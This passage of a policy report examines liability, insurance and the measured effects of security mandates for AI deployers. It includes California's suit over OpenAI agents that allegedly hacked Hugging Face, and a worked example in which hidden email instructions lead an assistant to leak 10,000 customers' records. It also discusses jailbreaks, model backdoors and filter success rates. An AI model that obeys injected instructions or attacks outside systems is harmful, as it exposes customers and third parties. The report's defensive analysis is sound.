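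The suit relies on two laws much older than AI. One prohibits unfair competition, including misleading statements to the public. The other covers public nuisances, which are activities that harm the community at large. California cities and counties used nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, who agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, and its claims included negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

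Much of the argument will be about whether the attack was foreseeable. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The fact that the vulnerability was unknown helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because a company can foresee that an agent with advanced hacking skills may find a vulnerability without knowing which one.

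*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it has strengthened safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may weaken the charge of unusual carelessness, but a common practice can still be unreasonable, as the court found in the tug owners' case.

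Bonta wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct. The state does not ask for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The case concerns a developer whose system attacked someone else, so a victory for California would not establish what a deployer owes its customers when an outsider hijacks its assistant. The case could still make companies more careful about security promises, because the complaint uses OpenAI's assurances as evidence of deception.

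### Contracts and insurance

Standard contracts for business software often limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the furniture shop pays £6,000 a year for its model and a flaw in it costs the shop £300,000, the shop can recover at most 2% of its loss from the provider. A large bank may negotiate a higher limit for data breaches. The shop usually has to accept the standard terms, and its customers can still sue it for the full amount because they never agreed to the limit.

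This leaves the shop with losses it cannot prevent. If the contracts protect the provider, it would have little financial reason to spend £50 per customer to remove a flaw that costs each one £500 a year. Making providers bear more of the loss would correct this, although they would raise their prices to cover it. A provider that had to pay for every attack might also refuse to serve customers who give an assistant broad permissions, which could itself improve security.

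Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss. Older policies often do not mention AI, so after an attack an insurer and its client may disagree about whether the policy applies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI to general liability policies. Separate cyber policies may still cover losses from a hijacked assistant. If the shop's policy covers the £300,000 loss with an excess of £10,000, the shop pays £10,000, but with an AI exclusion it pays the full £300,000.

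Insurers have reason to be cautious when many clients rent the same model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, whether or not they approve them. They also recommend that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from such rules.

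An insurer's security conditions can be as strict as a law. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a US electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers said the company used it only for the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could similarly ask a shop whether an employee approves its AI assistant's refunds. A shop that answered "yes" without checking might discover the mistake only when it made a claim.

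### Proposals for new US law

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects in federal court. Deployers would be liable in some cases, for instance if they substantially modified the system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate the same month, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a government testing programme before release. The existing federal arrangement for early access is officially voluntary. Of the two bills, only the AI LEAD Act would have much effect on an ordinary deployer's assistant.

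Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information audit the leading AI companies, and that another body supervise the auditors. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier developers. The two highest are not yet feasible. The audits would examine how well a company protects its weights and its customers' data, which a test of a single model does not.

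State attorneys general want Congress to act on AI in finance too, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. They do not want federal law to replace their own powers. In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 of them opposed a proposal to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A single federal rule would be cheaper for companies that operate in many states, but a weak one could remove stronger protection in California and New York.

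A common objection to licensing and compulsory testing is that they entrench large companies. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued since 2023 that some large companies encourage fear of AI because strict rules would burden their open-source competitors. Revenue thresholds like California's partly address this objection by exempting start-ups with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. They do not help a small vendor whose customers must demand audits, warranties and insurance from every supplier. A hospital that has to collect written confirmation from its vendors each year will find it easier to deal with one large vendor than with six small ones.

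The market already favours well-known companies, because buyers who cannot judge security may choose a familiar name. A cheap common test could help unknown vendors compete. The objection is therefore strongest against a licence that only a company with a large legal department can obtain, and much weaker against a rule that a hospital's assistant may open only the records it needs.

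## What mandates have done to security in practice

Researchers have measured the effects of several older cybersecurity rules. Some studies measure what organisations do, such as how quickly they install security fixes, and others measure harm, such as breaches. A rule can change behaviour without reducing harm, either because the required protection is weak or because attackers switch to another way in.

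### Patching deadlines for US agencies

In November 2021, CISA launched its list of exploited flaws and issued *BOD 22-01*, a directive that obliges US civilian agencies to fix every flaw on the list. Agencies had two weeks to fix most new flaws and six months for those with a CVE number from before 2021. From 2022, CISA usually gave them three weeks. Agencies must report their progress, and CISA grants no waivers. An agency that cannot fix a machine in time must take it off the network. The directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

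Companies can read the same list and deadlines as federal agencies but have no duty to meet them, so the two groups can be compared. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of 1.4 million organisations' internet-facing systems during 2023. The scans could detect 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the list, and 35% of the organisations had at least one of them. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a flaw by its deadline.

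The 63% is a relative difference, and the average absolute gap was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%, so agencies still missed almost half of these deadlines.

Factors other than the directive may explain some of the gap. Edwards found that organisations with more employees fix flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large. For example, if agencies fixed 39% of flaws on time, all other organisations 24%, and large companies 34%, the agencies' lead would be 15 points overall but only 5 over large companies. CISA also scans agencies' systems and regularly sends them its findings, and most companies don't get this help. The study has no figures from before 2021, so it can't show whether agencies were already faster.

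Government bodies as a group, however, were among the slowest to fix listed flaws. Edwards infers that state and local governments, which the directive does not bind, lag behind federal agencies. If so, the directive is a plausible cause of the difference, since both groups are public bodies, but federal agencies may also have more money and staff.

Edwards works for Bitsight, which sells assessments of how well organisations manage cyber risk. Bitsight benefits when readers worry about slow patching, but it has no obvious reason to flatter federal agencies in particular. Its scans cannot detect flaws inside an organisation's network, which is a more serious limitation.

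The list may also help organisations that are free to ignore it. Half of all detected cases of listed flaws were fixed within 174 days, which is far longer than three weeks but much shorter than the 621 days for other flaws. Much of the difference between listed and other flaws reflects severity, because critical flaws make up nearly 60% of the listed flaws Bitsight tracks and 30% of the others. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference. Critical flaws on the list disappeared 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, perhaps because companies followed the list or had heard about the attacks elsewhere.

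### Faster attacks and a three-day deadline

A fix prevents harm only if it is installed before an attack. According to figures in the 2021 directive, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day they became public, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. These figures count the first attack anywhere, so a particular agency may be attacked much later or never. But an agency that met every two-week deadline would still have been vulnerable when attackers began using at least half of the flaws. Edwards did not count break-ins, so the 15-point gap is evidence about behaviour, and the effect on harm is unknown.

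Patching in general seems to have slowed since then. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's yearly breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025 and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. According to the security company Tenable, organisations had fully fixed 38% a year earlier. These figures are not limited to federal agencies, so they do not show that the directive stopped working.

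CISA (2026) issued a new directive on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. It sets deadlines according to whether a machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. SecurityWeek describes the combinations that trigger the shortest deadline:

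| Machine | Flaw on CISA's list? | What an attacker can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed | Yes | Automate the attack or gain total control | 3 days |
| Publicly exposed | No | Automate the attack and gain total control | 3 days |
| Not publicly exposed | Yes | Automate the attack and gain total control | 3 days |
| Lower-risk combinations | Either | Less | 14 or 60 days |

In some cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the fix, because a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The longer deadlines for low-risk flaws should free staff to work on the urgent ones.

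Agencies must apply the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP requires its certified suppliers to follow matching rules from the same day and will revoke the certification of any that do not follow them after 7 March 2027. An AI company that sells a certified cloud service to agencies therefore risks losing its certification, a penalty that the agencies did not face under the 2021 directive.

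Deadlines of a few days were in use by then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order with such a deadline on Tuesday 27 October, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language that runs many websites. At the time, nobody knew how many attacks had succeeded.

Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects that the directive ranks flaws one at a time and does not account for what an attacker could reach after exploiting one. Greene wants agencies to remove unnecessary privileges as well, because they cannot patch everything. David C's rule of thumb for AI assistants is to limit what the system can reach, for the similar reason that some attacks will succeed.

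### Connected devices before and after the UK law

Britain published a voluntary code for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers in 2018. Among other things, it asked manufacturers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. In April 2024 this became a legal duty for companies that sell such devices in the UK, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, report the results of a yearly check of popular manufacturers' websites around the world:

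| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Voluntary code |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Voluntary code |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Voluntary code |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Voluntary code |
| 2023 | 24.0% (much larger sample) | Voluntary code |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Law |

The law's apparent effect on the share depends heavily on the starting year. The share was already rising by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022. At that pace it would have reached 40.2% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure, which suggests that the law made no difference. But the researchers greatly enlarged their sample in 2023, and the added companies pulled the share down. From 2023, the share rose by 8.3 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace.

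New companies also lower the average. Of the 68 manufacturers in the 2025 sample that were not in the previous one, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the other 423. A market that keeps attracting new sellers may never reach full compliance, even if every established company eventually complies.

A stricter test, which counts only manufacturers that have both a policy and a timetable for responding to reports, gives better evidence that the UK law had some effect. The law requires both, and the researchers have checked for the timetable since 2020. The share of manufacturers that passed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, then rose from about 21% to 27.7% in 2025. That year, 30 manufacturers from the previous sample began to pass and two stopped. Some of the new policies mention the UK law by name.

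British retailers also have duties under the law. When the researchers checked the popular manufacturers stocked by 15 retailers, all of those at three UK shops complied, and more than 60% complied at every retailer in the sample. Big shops tend to stock established brands, which are more likely to have a policy anyway, so the law does not fully explain these rates. Still, British shoppers encounter far fewer non-compliant manufacturers than the worldwide figure of 59.5% suggests.

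These figures measure whether a company has published a policy. Panesar and colleagues consider such policies one of the few signs of a company's attitude to security visible to outsiders, but a manufacturer can publish an email address and never read the messages. The survey did not count attacks on devices, so it gives no direct evidence that the law has reduced attacks.

### Breaches after four US interventions

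Grindal's 2021 dissertation, *What Work?*, looked for an effect on breaches themselves. Many US states require companies to report breaches to the state, and Grindal combined these reports into a record of breaches over time. The dissertation tested four interventions with segmented time-series regression, which fits one trend to the period before an intervention and another to the period after it. A sudden drop or a flatter trend afterward suggests an effect.

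| Intervention | Change in reported breaches |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts data security law | No effect found |
| HITECH Act, which strengthened US health-privacy rules | No effect found |
| Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham | No effect found |
| New York's rules for financial companies (Part 500) | About 27 fewer in the following year |

All four aimed to make companies set up security programmes, backed by civil penalties. New York's rules stand out for their detail and supervision. McGinn, Rivera and Shreve (2019), in *3 key areas where the NYDFS ups the ante on cybersecurity*, describe areas where the rules require more than others do. Companies must also certify their compliance to the regulator each year. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rules seemed to work.

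One positive result out of four could also be luck. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing an effect that was not there, at least one of the four would show a false effect about 19% of the time. Something else in New York's financial industry may also have changed at about the same time, and a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate its effect from that of the rules. The rules took effect in stages over two years, so it is harder to say when breaches should have begun to fall. Grindal controlled for these stages and for changes in reporting requirements, and warns against assuming that similar rules would work elsewhere.

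The finding is still among the most useful for AI, because it concerns breaches and because the rules cover practices that deployers of AI systems also need, such as limiting access and keeping audit trails. But it is too fragile to use for predicting how many attacks a similar AI rule would prevent.

### Breach-notification laws

In 2003, California became the first US state to require companies to notify people when their data was breached, and by 2018 every state had such a law. The laws were supposed to make companies improve their security for fear of bad publicity, and to let customers take their business elsewhere. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no sign that breaches became fewer or smaller.

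They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that have just passed a law with the change elsewhere over the same years. If yearly breaches rose from 20 to 26 in a state with a new law and from 20 to 30 in states without one, the estimated effect would be four fewer breaches a year. Unlike a before-and-after comparison in one state, this method removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as a general increase in hacking.

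The study covers 2005 to 2019 and found no effect across different types of company, breach and law. Laws that let people sue did no better than the rest. Greenwood says in George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024) that one reason may be a "general numbness" among the public, who hear about so many breaches that another one does little damage to a company's reputation.

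The study could miss a real effect for two reasons. Notification laws apply based on where the affected people live, so a national company with customers in California already had to notify them from 2003, before the data begin. A later law in Ohio would have changed little for that company. The study is therefore a better test of adding another state's law than of having any notification law at all. A new law also makes companies disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, which could mask a fall in the true number.

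Vaaler and Greenwood partly avoid the second problem by also examining identity theft and fraud in data from the Federal Trade Commission instead of companies' own reports. In line with earlier research, they found less identity theft in the early years (2005 to 2010), but they found no significant change over the whole period. Perhaps people took warnings more seriously when they were new.

Penalties may matter more than notification itself. The laws' provisions vary by state and year of enactment. In the working paper *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) studied how companies respond to these differences and linked stricter sanctions to fewer breaches. But Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect even for laws that expose companies to lawsuits.

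### Stolen data after the GDPR

Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, also used difference-in-differences and found that the GDPR reduced a measure of stolen data on illicit markets by 60%. Criminals offer this data for sale whether or not the victim reports a breach, so the result depends less on companies' honesty than a count of breach notifications does.

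However, this method can count attacks as prevented when they have only moved elsewhere. Suppose criminals steal 100 sets of data a year in Europe and 100 in the comparison countries, then move 40 of their European attacks to the comparison countries. Europe now has 60 thefts and the others have 140. Europe's figure is 57% below theirs, but the total is still 200. European companies are safer in this example, so the result is still relevant to whether deployers are more exposed where security is voluntary. It is much weaker evidence on whether the world would be safer if every country passed the same law.

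The GDPR also requires companies to collect less personal data and delete what they no longer need. If the fall happened mainly because companies held less data, a law that only required stronger security might not have the same effect. For an AI system, the comparable measure would be to keep customer records out of the training data and limit what the assistant can look up.

### Voluntary investment in hospitals

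Opponents of mandates can cite *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014). It covers 2,386 US healthcare organisations over five years, as Johnson explains in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*. Organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one. Investment also did less good under outside regulatory pressure than when it was voluntary.

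Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an organisation is to suffer a failure at a given moment if it has not had one yet. Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower failure rate without a law, but only about a 0.9% lower rate with one. However, the law itself was associated with a much lower failure rate. The table applies the published coefficients to three invented levels of spending and sets the failure rate of an organisation with no spending and no law at 100.

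| Proactive spending | Failure rate without a law | Failure rate with a law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21 |
| 20 units | 44 | 18 |
| 40 units | 19 | 15 |

Organisations under a law had fewer failures at all three levels. Extra spending achieved less for these organisations partly because they had less risk left to remove. Organisations without a law would do better only above about 48 units. The study therefore supports the claim that voluntary investment does more per dollar, but it does not show that hospitals would have been safer without the law.

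The law's apparent effect is also suspiciously large. A fall of almost 80% is hard to reconcile with Vaaler and Greenwood's study, which found no effect over the same years and many more. States with a law may have differed from the others in ways the model did not include. The evidence that a law weakens the benefit of proactive spending is of borderline statistical significance.

Comparisons of voluntary and compelled security investment suffer from a selection problem, because organisations that invest voluntarily differ from those that wait until they must. Suppose careful hospitals have a 4% yearly chance of a breach, careless ones have a 10% chance, and a certain control cuts either figure by a quarter. If the careful hospitals buy it voluntarily and the careless ones buy it only when a law makes them, their risks fall to 3% and 7.5%. The control works equally well in both groups, and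 the law reduces risk by more percentage points per hospital (2.5 instead of 1) because it reaches the hospitals most at risk. But a researcher who compared the two groups afterwards might conclude that the control works far better when hospitals choose it.

Kwon and Johnson statistically corrected for self-selection and controlled for factors such as the number of beds and whether a hospital was academic. The self-selection correction depends on correctly modelling why some hospitals invest early. It can't fully account for anything nobody recorded, such as whether a hospital's director takes security seriously.

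Mandates could also plausibly make security spending less effective. According to a student's summary of the study, Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, an organisation under a mandate may concentrate on meeting the requirements instead of analysing its own threats. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied a related problem in more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They argue that some hospitals adopt security practices in substance and others only symbolically, and that this affects how much security spending reduces breaches.

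An earlier study suggests that mandates most benefit organisations with immature security. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, analysed 243 hospitals and divided them by the maturity of their security operations. Compliance significantly improved security in the immature hospitals and made no difference in the mature ones. The study measured perceived compliance rather than compliance confirmed by inspectors, so the result is only moderately strong. It makes sense, though, because an experienced security team already does most of what a rule requires, while a hospital without such a team gets a list of things to do.

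### What US investors learned from mandatory disclosure

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees this work. Companies must also report serious incidents separately and promptly. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of the annual descriptions filed in 2024.

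The companies largely complied, and most of what they wrote was new rather than moved from elsewhere in the report. The quality varied mainly with company size and did not depend on whether the company had suffered a cyber incident or had known IT weaknesses. Share prices hardly reacted, and analysts paid little attention.

The case of the telecoms company AT&T shows how little such a description may reveal. Its February 2024 report described the committee that oversees security and a large team of trained professionals. In April, attackers copied records of customers' calls and texts from AT&T's space on another company's cloud platform, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July. The description may have been entirely accurate, since a company with a committee and a security team can still have a badly protected cloud account.

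Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer several explanations for the weak response. Investors may already have learned the important facts from incident reports, or may find the descriptions uninformative. Companies also have reason to be vague, because details of their defences could help an attacker. Industry experts told the researchers that the rule's main value was making companies document their own processes. The study covers only the first year and does not measure whether security improved, so it can't rule out a benefit inside the companies.

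### Which results should carry over to AI

The rules differ in how specific they are, how soon companies must act, who checks and what happens to those who fail:

| Rule | What it demands | Deadline | Who can check | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patching directive of 2021 | Fix each listed flaw | Usually 2 or 3 weeks | CISA, through scans and reports | None for lateness | Agencies met more deadlines, by about 15 points |
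| UK device law | Publish a reporting policy and timetable | April 2024 | Anyone who visits the website | Large fines | More policies, though numbers were already rising |
| New York's financial rules | Listed controls and a security programme | Stages over 2 years | The regulator | Fines | About 27 fewer breaches in a year |
| Breach-notification laws | Tell people after a breach | After each breach | Hard to check if a company stays silent | Varies by state | No lasting fall in breaches |
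| SEC's annual disclosure | Describe how the company manages risk | Yearly | Anyone can read it, but few can verify it | SEC enforcement | Little reaction from investors |

There are too few cases to separate the effect of a penalty from that of a clear deadline or regular checks. But agencies outperformed companies even though the 2021 directive did not penalise lateness, which suggests that a specific task, a deadline and checks by an authority can change behaviour without a fine. The rules that mainly required companies to publish or send information have the weakest record of preventing harm.

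The patching result should carry over best to the ordinary software around AI models. The Langflow flaw that CISA listed in 2025 had a CVE number and a fix, like any other listed flaw. A similar rule could give companies a day to remove a malicious package release, such as the ones of LiteLLM, and replace every key it could have stolen. An inspector could check both steps from a company's records.

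A duty to publish a disclosure policy should work for AI vendors much as it did for device manufacturers, since it costs little and anyone can check whether a vendor has complied. Many of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no reporting channel, so the duty could improve current practice. The policies would bring in more reports, but they would not give vendors a way to fix a jailbreak.

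There is much less reason to expect the patching result to apply to prompt injection, because installing a patch usually removes the flaw, while a filter stops only some attacks. Suppose a law raises the share of deployers with a certain safeguard by 15 points, the average gap in Edwards's study, and every deployer faces the same risk. If the safeguard stops 82% of attacks, as Anthropic's improved set did for one browser agent, the total number of successful attacks falls by about 12%. If it stops 27%, as the safeguards on a screen-operating agent did after 200 attempts, the total falls by 4%. Both reductions would be smaller if attackers learned to get past the safeguard.

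New York's rules are the closest model for limits on an assistant's permissions, since they require specific controls and a regulator examines the companies. The 2013 hospital study suggests that a rule requiring such limits would help a furniture shop with no security staff more than a bank that already restricts what its software can access, but New York's rules cover only the bank.

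## One deployer under voluntary and mandatory rules

Suppose a stranger emails the furniture shop with a question about a sofa. Hidden instructions in the email make the assistant look up 10,000 customers' orders and send their names, addresses and purchases to the stranger. The shop rents the model from a provider, but the shop's own software lets the assistant read the whole order database. If that software had restricted each query to the sender's own account, the model could have followed the instructions without exposing other customers' records.

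The shop's legal position depends on where it trades. In the US, no sector-specific security rule applies to it. In the EU, it has to comply with the GDPR, but its email assistant is not high-risk under the AI Act. The third case is the same attack on an EU employer whose AI system ranks job applicants, after the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. The instructions would arrive in a CV, and the stolen records would belong to applicants. The fourth case is a New York bank that answers customers' emails with an AI assistant.

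### The same leak in four settings

No rule requires the US retailer to test the assistant or restrict its access. The Federal Trade Commission could argue afterwards that such open access was an unfair practice, so the retailer has a reason to be careful but no list of controls to follow. The provider has to tell the retailer only what their contract requires. State laws require companies to notify people of breaches, but many cover only certain kinds of data, such as bank account numbers, so a leak of names and sofa orders might not require notice.

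The GDPR requires the EU retailer to have "appropriate" security and names regular testing as one measure that may be appropriate. A data-protection authority could well decide that an assistant open to strangers should never have had access to every order, but probably only after the leak. The AI Act adds little. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that deployers must support their employees' understanding of AI and that providers must design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI. The retailer could meet both requirements and still leave the database open.

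The employer gets the most information in advance. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could change it. If the provider tested the ranker with access to one CV at a time, the employer would know not to rely on the result after connecting the ranker to every applicant's file. The provider must also build in protection against attacks, but it usually assesses its own work. A system whose design first went on sale before the rules took effect could be exempt.

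It is unclear whether the employer's leak would count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting of rights violations to those that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its three examples all involve discrimination, including by a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender. If the leak counts, the employer must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours is considered unreachable under the draft, and its duties pass to the deployer. The employer might then have to investigate a model it cannot inspect.

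The New York bank's duty comes closest to the control that would have stopped the leak. According to StrongDM, which sells access-control software, the state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, Part 500, limits users' access to confidential information to what their work requires. The bank must also review these privileges every year. A bank might argue that an assistant isn't a "user", but the assistant's account opens the same records as an employee's. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Section 500.5* also requires the bank to have a qualified tester, who may be an employee, attack its systems from inside and outside at least once a year.

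The bank has to get security promises from its provider by contract. Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024) describes guidance that recommends prompt notice of security events and warranties about the secure use of confidential data. But the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in 2025 that companies remain accountable for protecting consumers when they use outside suppliers (Insurance Journal, *NY Insurance Regulator Warns of Cyber Threats From Third-Party Service Providers*, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury points out that the bank's 72-hour reporting duty also covers incidents at those suppliers.

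| | US retailer | EU retailer, not high-risk | EU employer, high-risk | New York bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control required beforehand | None by name | "Appropriate" security for personal data | The provider builds in protection, the employer follows the instructions, and the GDPR applies | Access limited to what the work requires |
| Who had to test | Nobody by name | The retailer, where appropriate | The provider, before sale | The bank, at least yearly |
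| What the provider had to tell the deployer | Whatever the contract says | Breaches it discovers while handling the retailer's data | Tested and expected security, and known limits | Whatever the bank's contract requires, including notice of incidents |
| Who must hear, and when | Customers and often the state, if the data is covered, with deadlines that vary | The data-protection authority within 72 hours, and customers if their risk is high | As for the EU retailer, plus the provider immediately and the AI authorities within 15 days if the incident is serious | The regulator within 72 hours, and customers under state law |
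| Who pays | The retailer, less any recovery from the provider, and customers for losses they cannot recover | The same, plus possible fines and compensation | The same as for the EU retailer, with possible AI Act fines for the employer or provider | The bank, less any recovery from the provider, plus possible penalties |

### How much the rule changes

A legal duty prevents a leak only if it leads a company to install a control that works. To separate the effect of the duty from the strength of the control, suppose the same company could face either voluntary or mandatory rules, with everything else the same.

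The cost per record, $166, comes from ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. It is the average for customers' personal data, given in a passage on breaches of AI tools that employees use without approval. The other figures are invented.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 100 |
| Attempts that leak all 10,000 records, with open access | 0.1% |
| Attempts that leak all 10,000 records, with restricted permissions | 0.01% |
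| Company's cost per record | $166 |
| Share of that cost recovered from the provider | 10% |

The 0.01% allows for mistakes in the code that enforces the permissions.

With open access, the company expects 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. Each leak costs it $1.66 million, of which it recovers a tenth, so its exposure is about $149,000 a year. If c is the chance that the company has a control installed and e is the share of leaks the control prevents, then

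exposure = $149,400 × (1 − c × e)

For restricted permissions, e is 90%. The table compares them with two filters, whose strengths are the reductions in successful attacks that Anthropic measured for its safeguards on two different agents. Nobody knows whether the filters would stop the same share of large leaks.

| Control | Exposure if c is 50% | Exposure if c is 90% | Saving from the higher c |
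|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that stops 27% | $129,000 | $113,000 | $16,000 |
| Filter that stops 82% | $88,000 | $39,000 | $49,000 |
| Restricted permissions that stop 90% | $82,000 | $28,000 | $54,000 |

Moving from a 50% chance of installing the weak filter to a 90% chance of restricting permissions saves about $101,000 a year. Raising the chance of installation alone would save $16,000, and switching to the stronger control alone would save $47,000. The remaining $38,000 requires both changes, because raising the chance of installation saves more when the control is stronger. Making the weak filter compulsory would therefore save less than a voluntary regime in which half of companies restricted permissions.

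A rise from 50% to 90% is a generous estimate of a mandate's effect. In Edwards's study, US agencies with patching deadlines did about 15 percentage points better than other organisations. With restricted permissions, a rise from 50% to 65% would save about $20,000, compared with $54,000 for a rise to 90%.

The 50% starting point may also be too high. In IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data. Roughly one in five reported an attack on their AI, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. If "access controls" meant the same thing in both answers, about 4% of the organisations with controls reported an attack on their AI, compared with 31% of those without. That would be an 87% reduction, close to the 90% assumed for restricted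 permissions.

This is weak support for the assumption. Every organisation in the survey had suffered some kind of breach, so the survey left out companies whose controls had kept out every attacker. An organisation may also judge its controls improper only after an attack has got past them. IBM sells security products, so it benefits when companies buy more controls.

The figure of $1.66 million for one leak may be too low. In the survey, breaches caused by prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, though the organisations surveyed may have been larger than the furniture shop or lost more records. Using that average would multiply every exposure by about 3.5 but would not change the percentage saved.

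### When fewer leaks cost the deployer more

The calculation leaves out fines imposed only under the mandatory regime. With restricted permissions, raising the chance of installation from 50% to 90% cuts expected leaks by 65%, from 0.055 to 0.019 a year. An extra fine of about $2.8 million per leak would cancel the company's saving, even though its customers would suffer far fewer leaks.

New York's regulator has imposed larger penalties than that. The software vendor Kaseya's *NY DFS Cybersecurity Regulation (23 NYCRR 500)* lists settlements of $4.25 million with OneMain Financial, $4.5 million with EyeMed and $30 million with Robinhood. If a $4.25 million penalty followed more than two-thirds of leaks, the bank would be more exposed than a similar company under voluntary rules. Penalties that frequent are unlikely for a bank that had restricted its assistant properly, because the regulator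 found that these companies lacked required controls. Some of IBM's cost figures already include fines, so adding the full penalty would count part of it twice.

Contracts can lower the company's financial exposure without making customers' records any safer. If the company recovered half its costs from the provider instead of a tenth, its exposure with restricted permissions and a 50% chance of installation would fall from $82,000 to $46,000, and the provider would pay the difference.

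### Poisoned components and copied models

Suppose the records leak through a malicious package release instead, as could have happened to users of LiteLLM in March 2026. A rule that made companies pin versions and delay routine updates could work about as well as one that spread restricted permissions, but none of the four companies is explicitly required to take either precaution. The bank's yearly test would almost certainly miss a release available for about 40 minutes, but it could reveal that the bank's software always installs the newest version.

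A backdoor in the rented model is much harder to deal with, because even a provider required to guard against poisoning has no reliable way to find a hidden trigger. If a scan caught 5% of backdoors, raising its use from 50% to 90% would cut the expected loss by only two percentage points (0.4 × 5%). Restricted permissions would do more, because a backdoored assistant that can open only one customer's orders can't leak 10,000 orders.

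If somebody copies the shop's rented model, the shop loses almost nothing directly, so it has almost no exposure under either voluntary or mandatory rules. A bank that trained its own fraud detector has more to lose, because criminals could test fraudulent payments on the copy until some passed. But Article 15 of the AI Act does not name model copying, and the Act does not classify fraud detection as a high-risk use.

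| Attack | Voluntary standards | Binding rules | Best control for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Limit permissions and test | Access limits for New York financial companies, "appropriate" security under the GDPR | Restricted permissions, which are strong against mass leaks |
| Jailbreak | Resist adversarial attacks | Article 15 may not cover authorised users | Filters, which determined users can get past |
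| Adversarial example | Resist adversarial attacks | Article 15, for high-risk systems | A second check outside the model |
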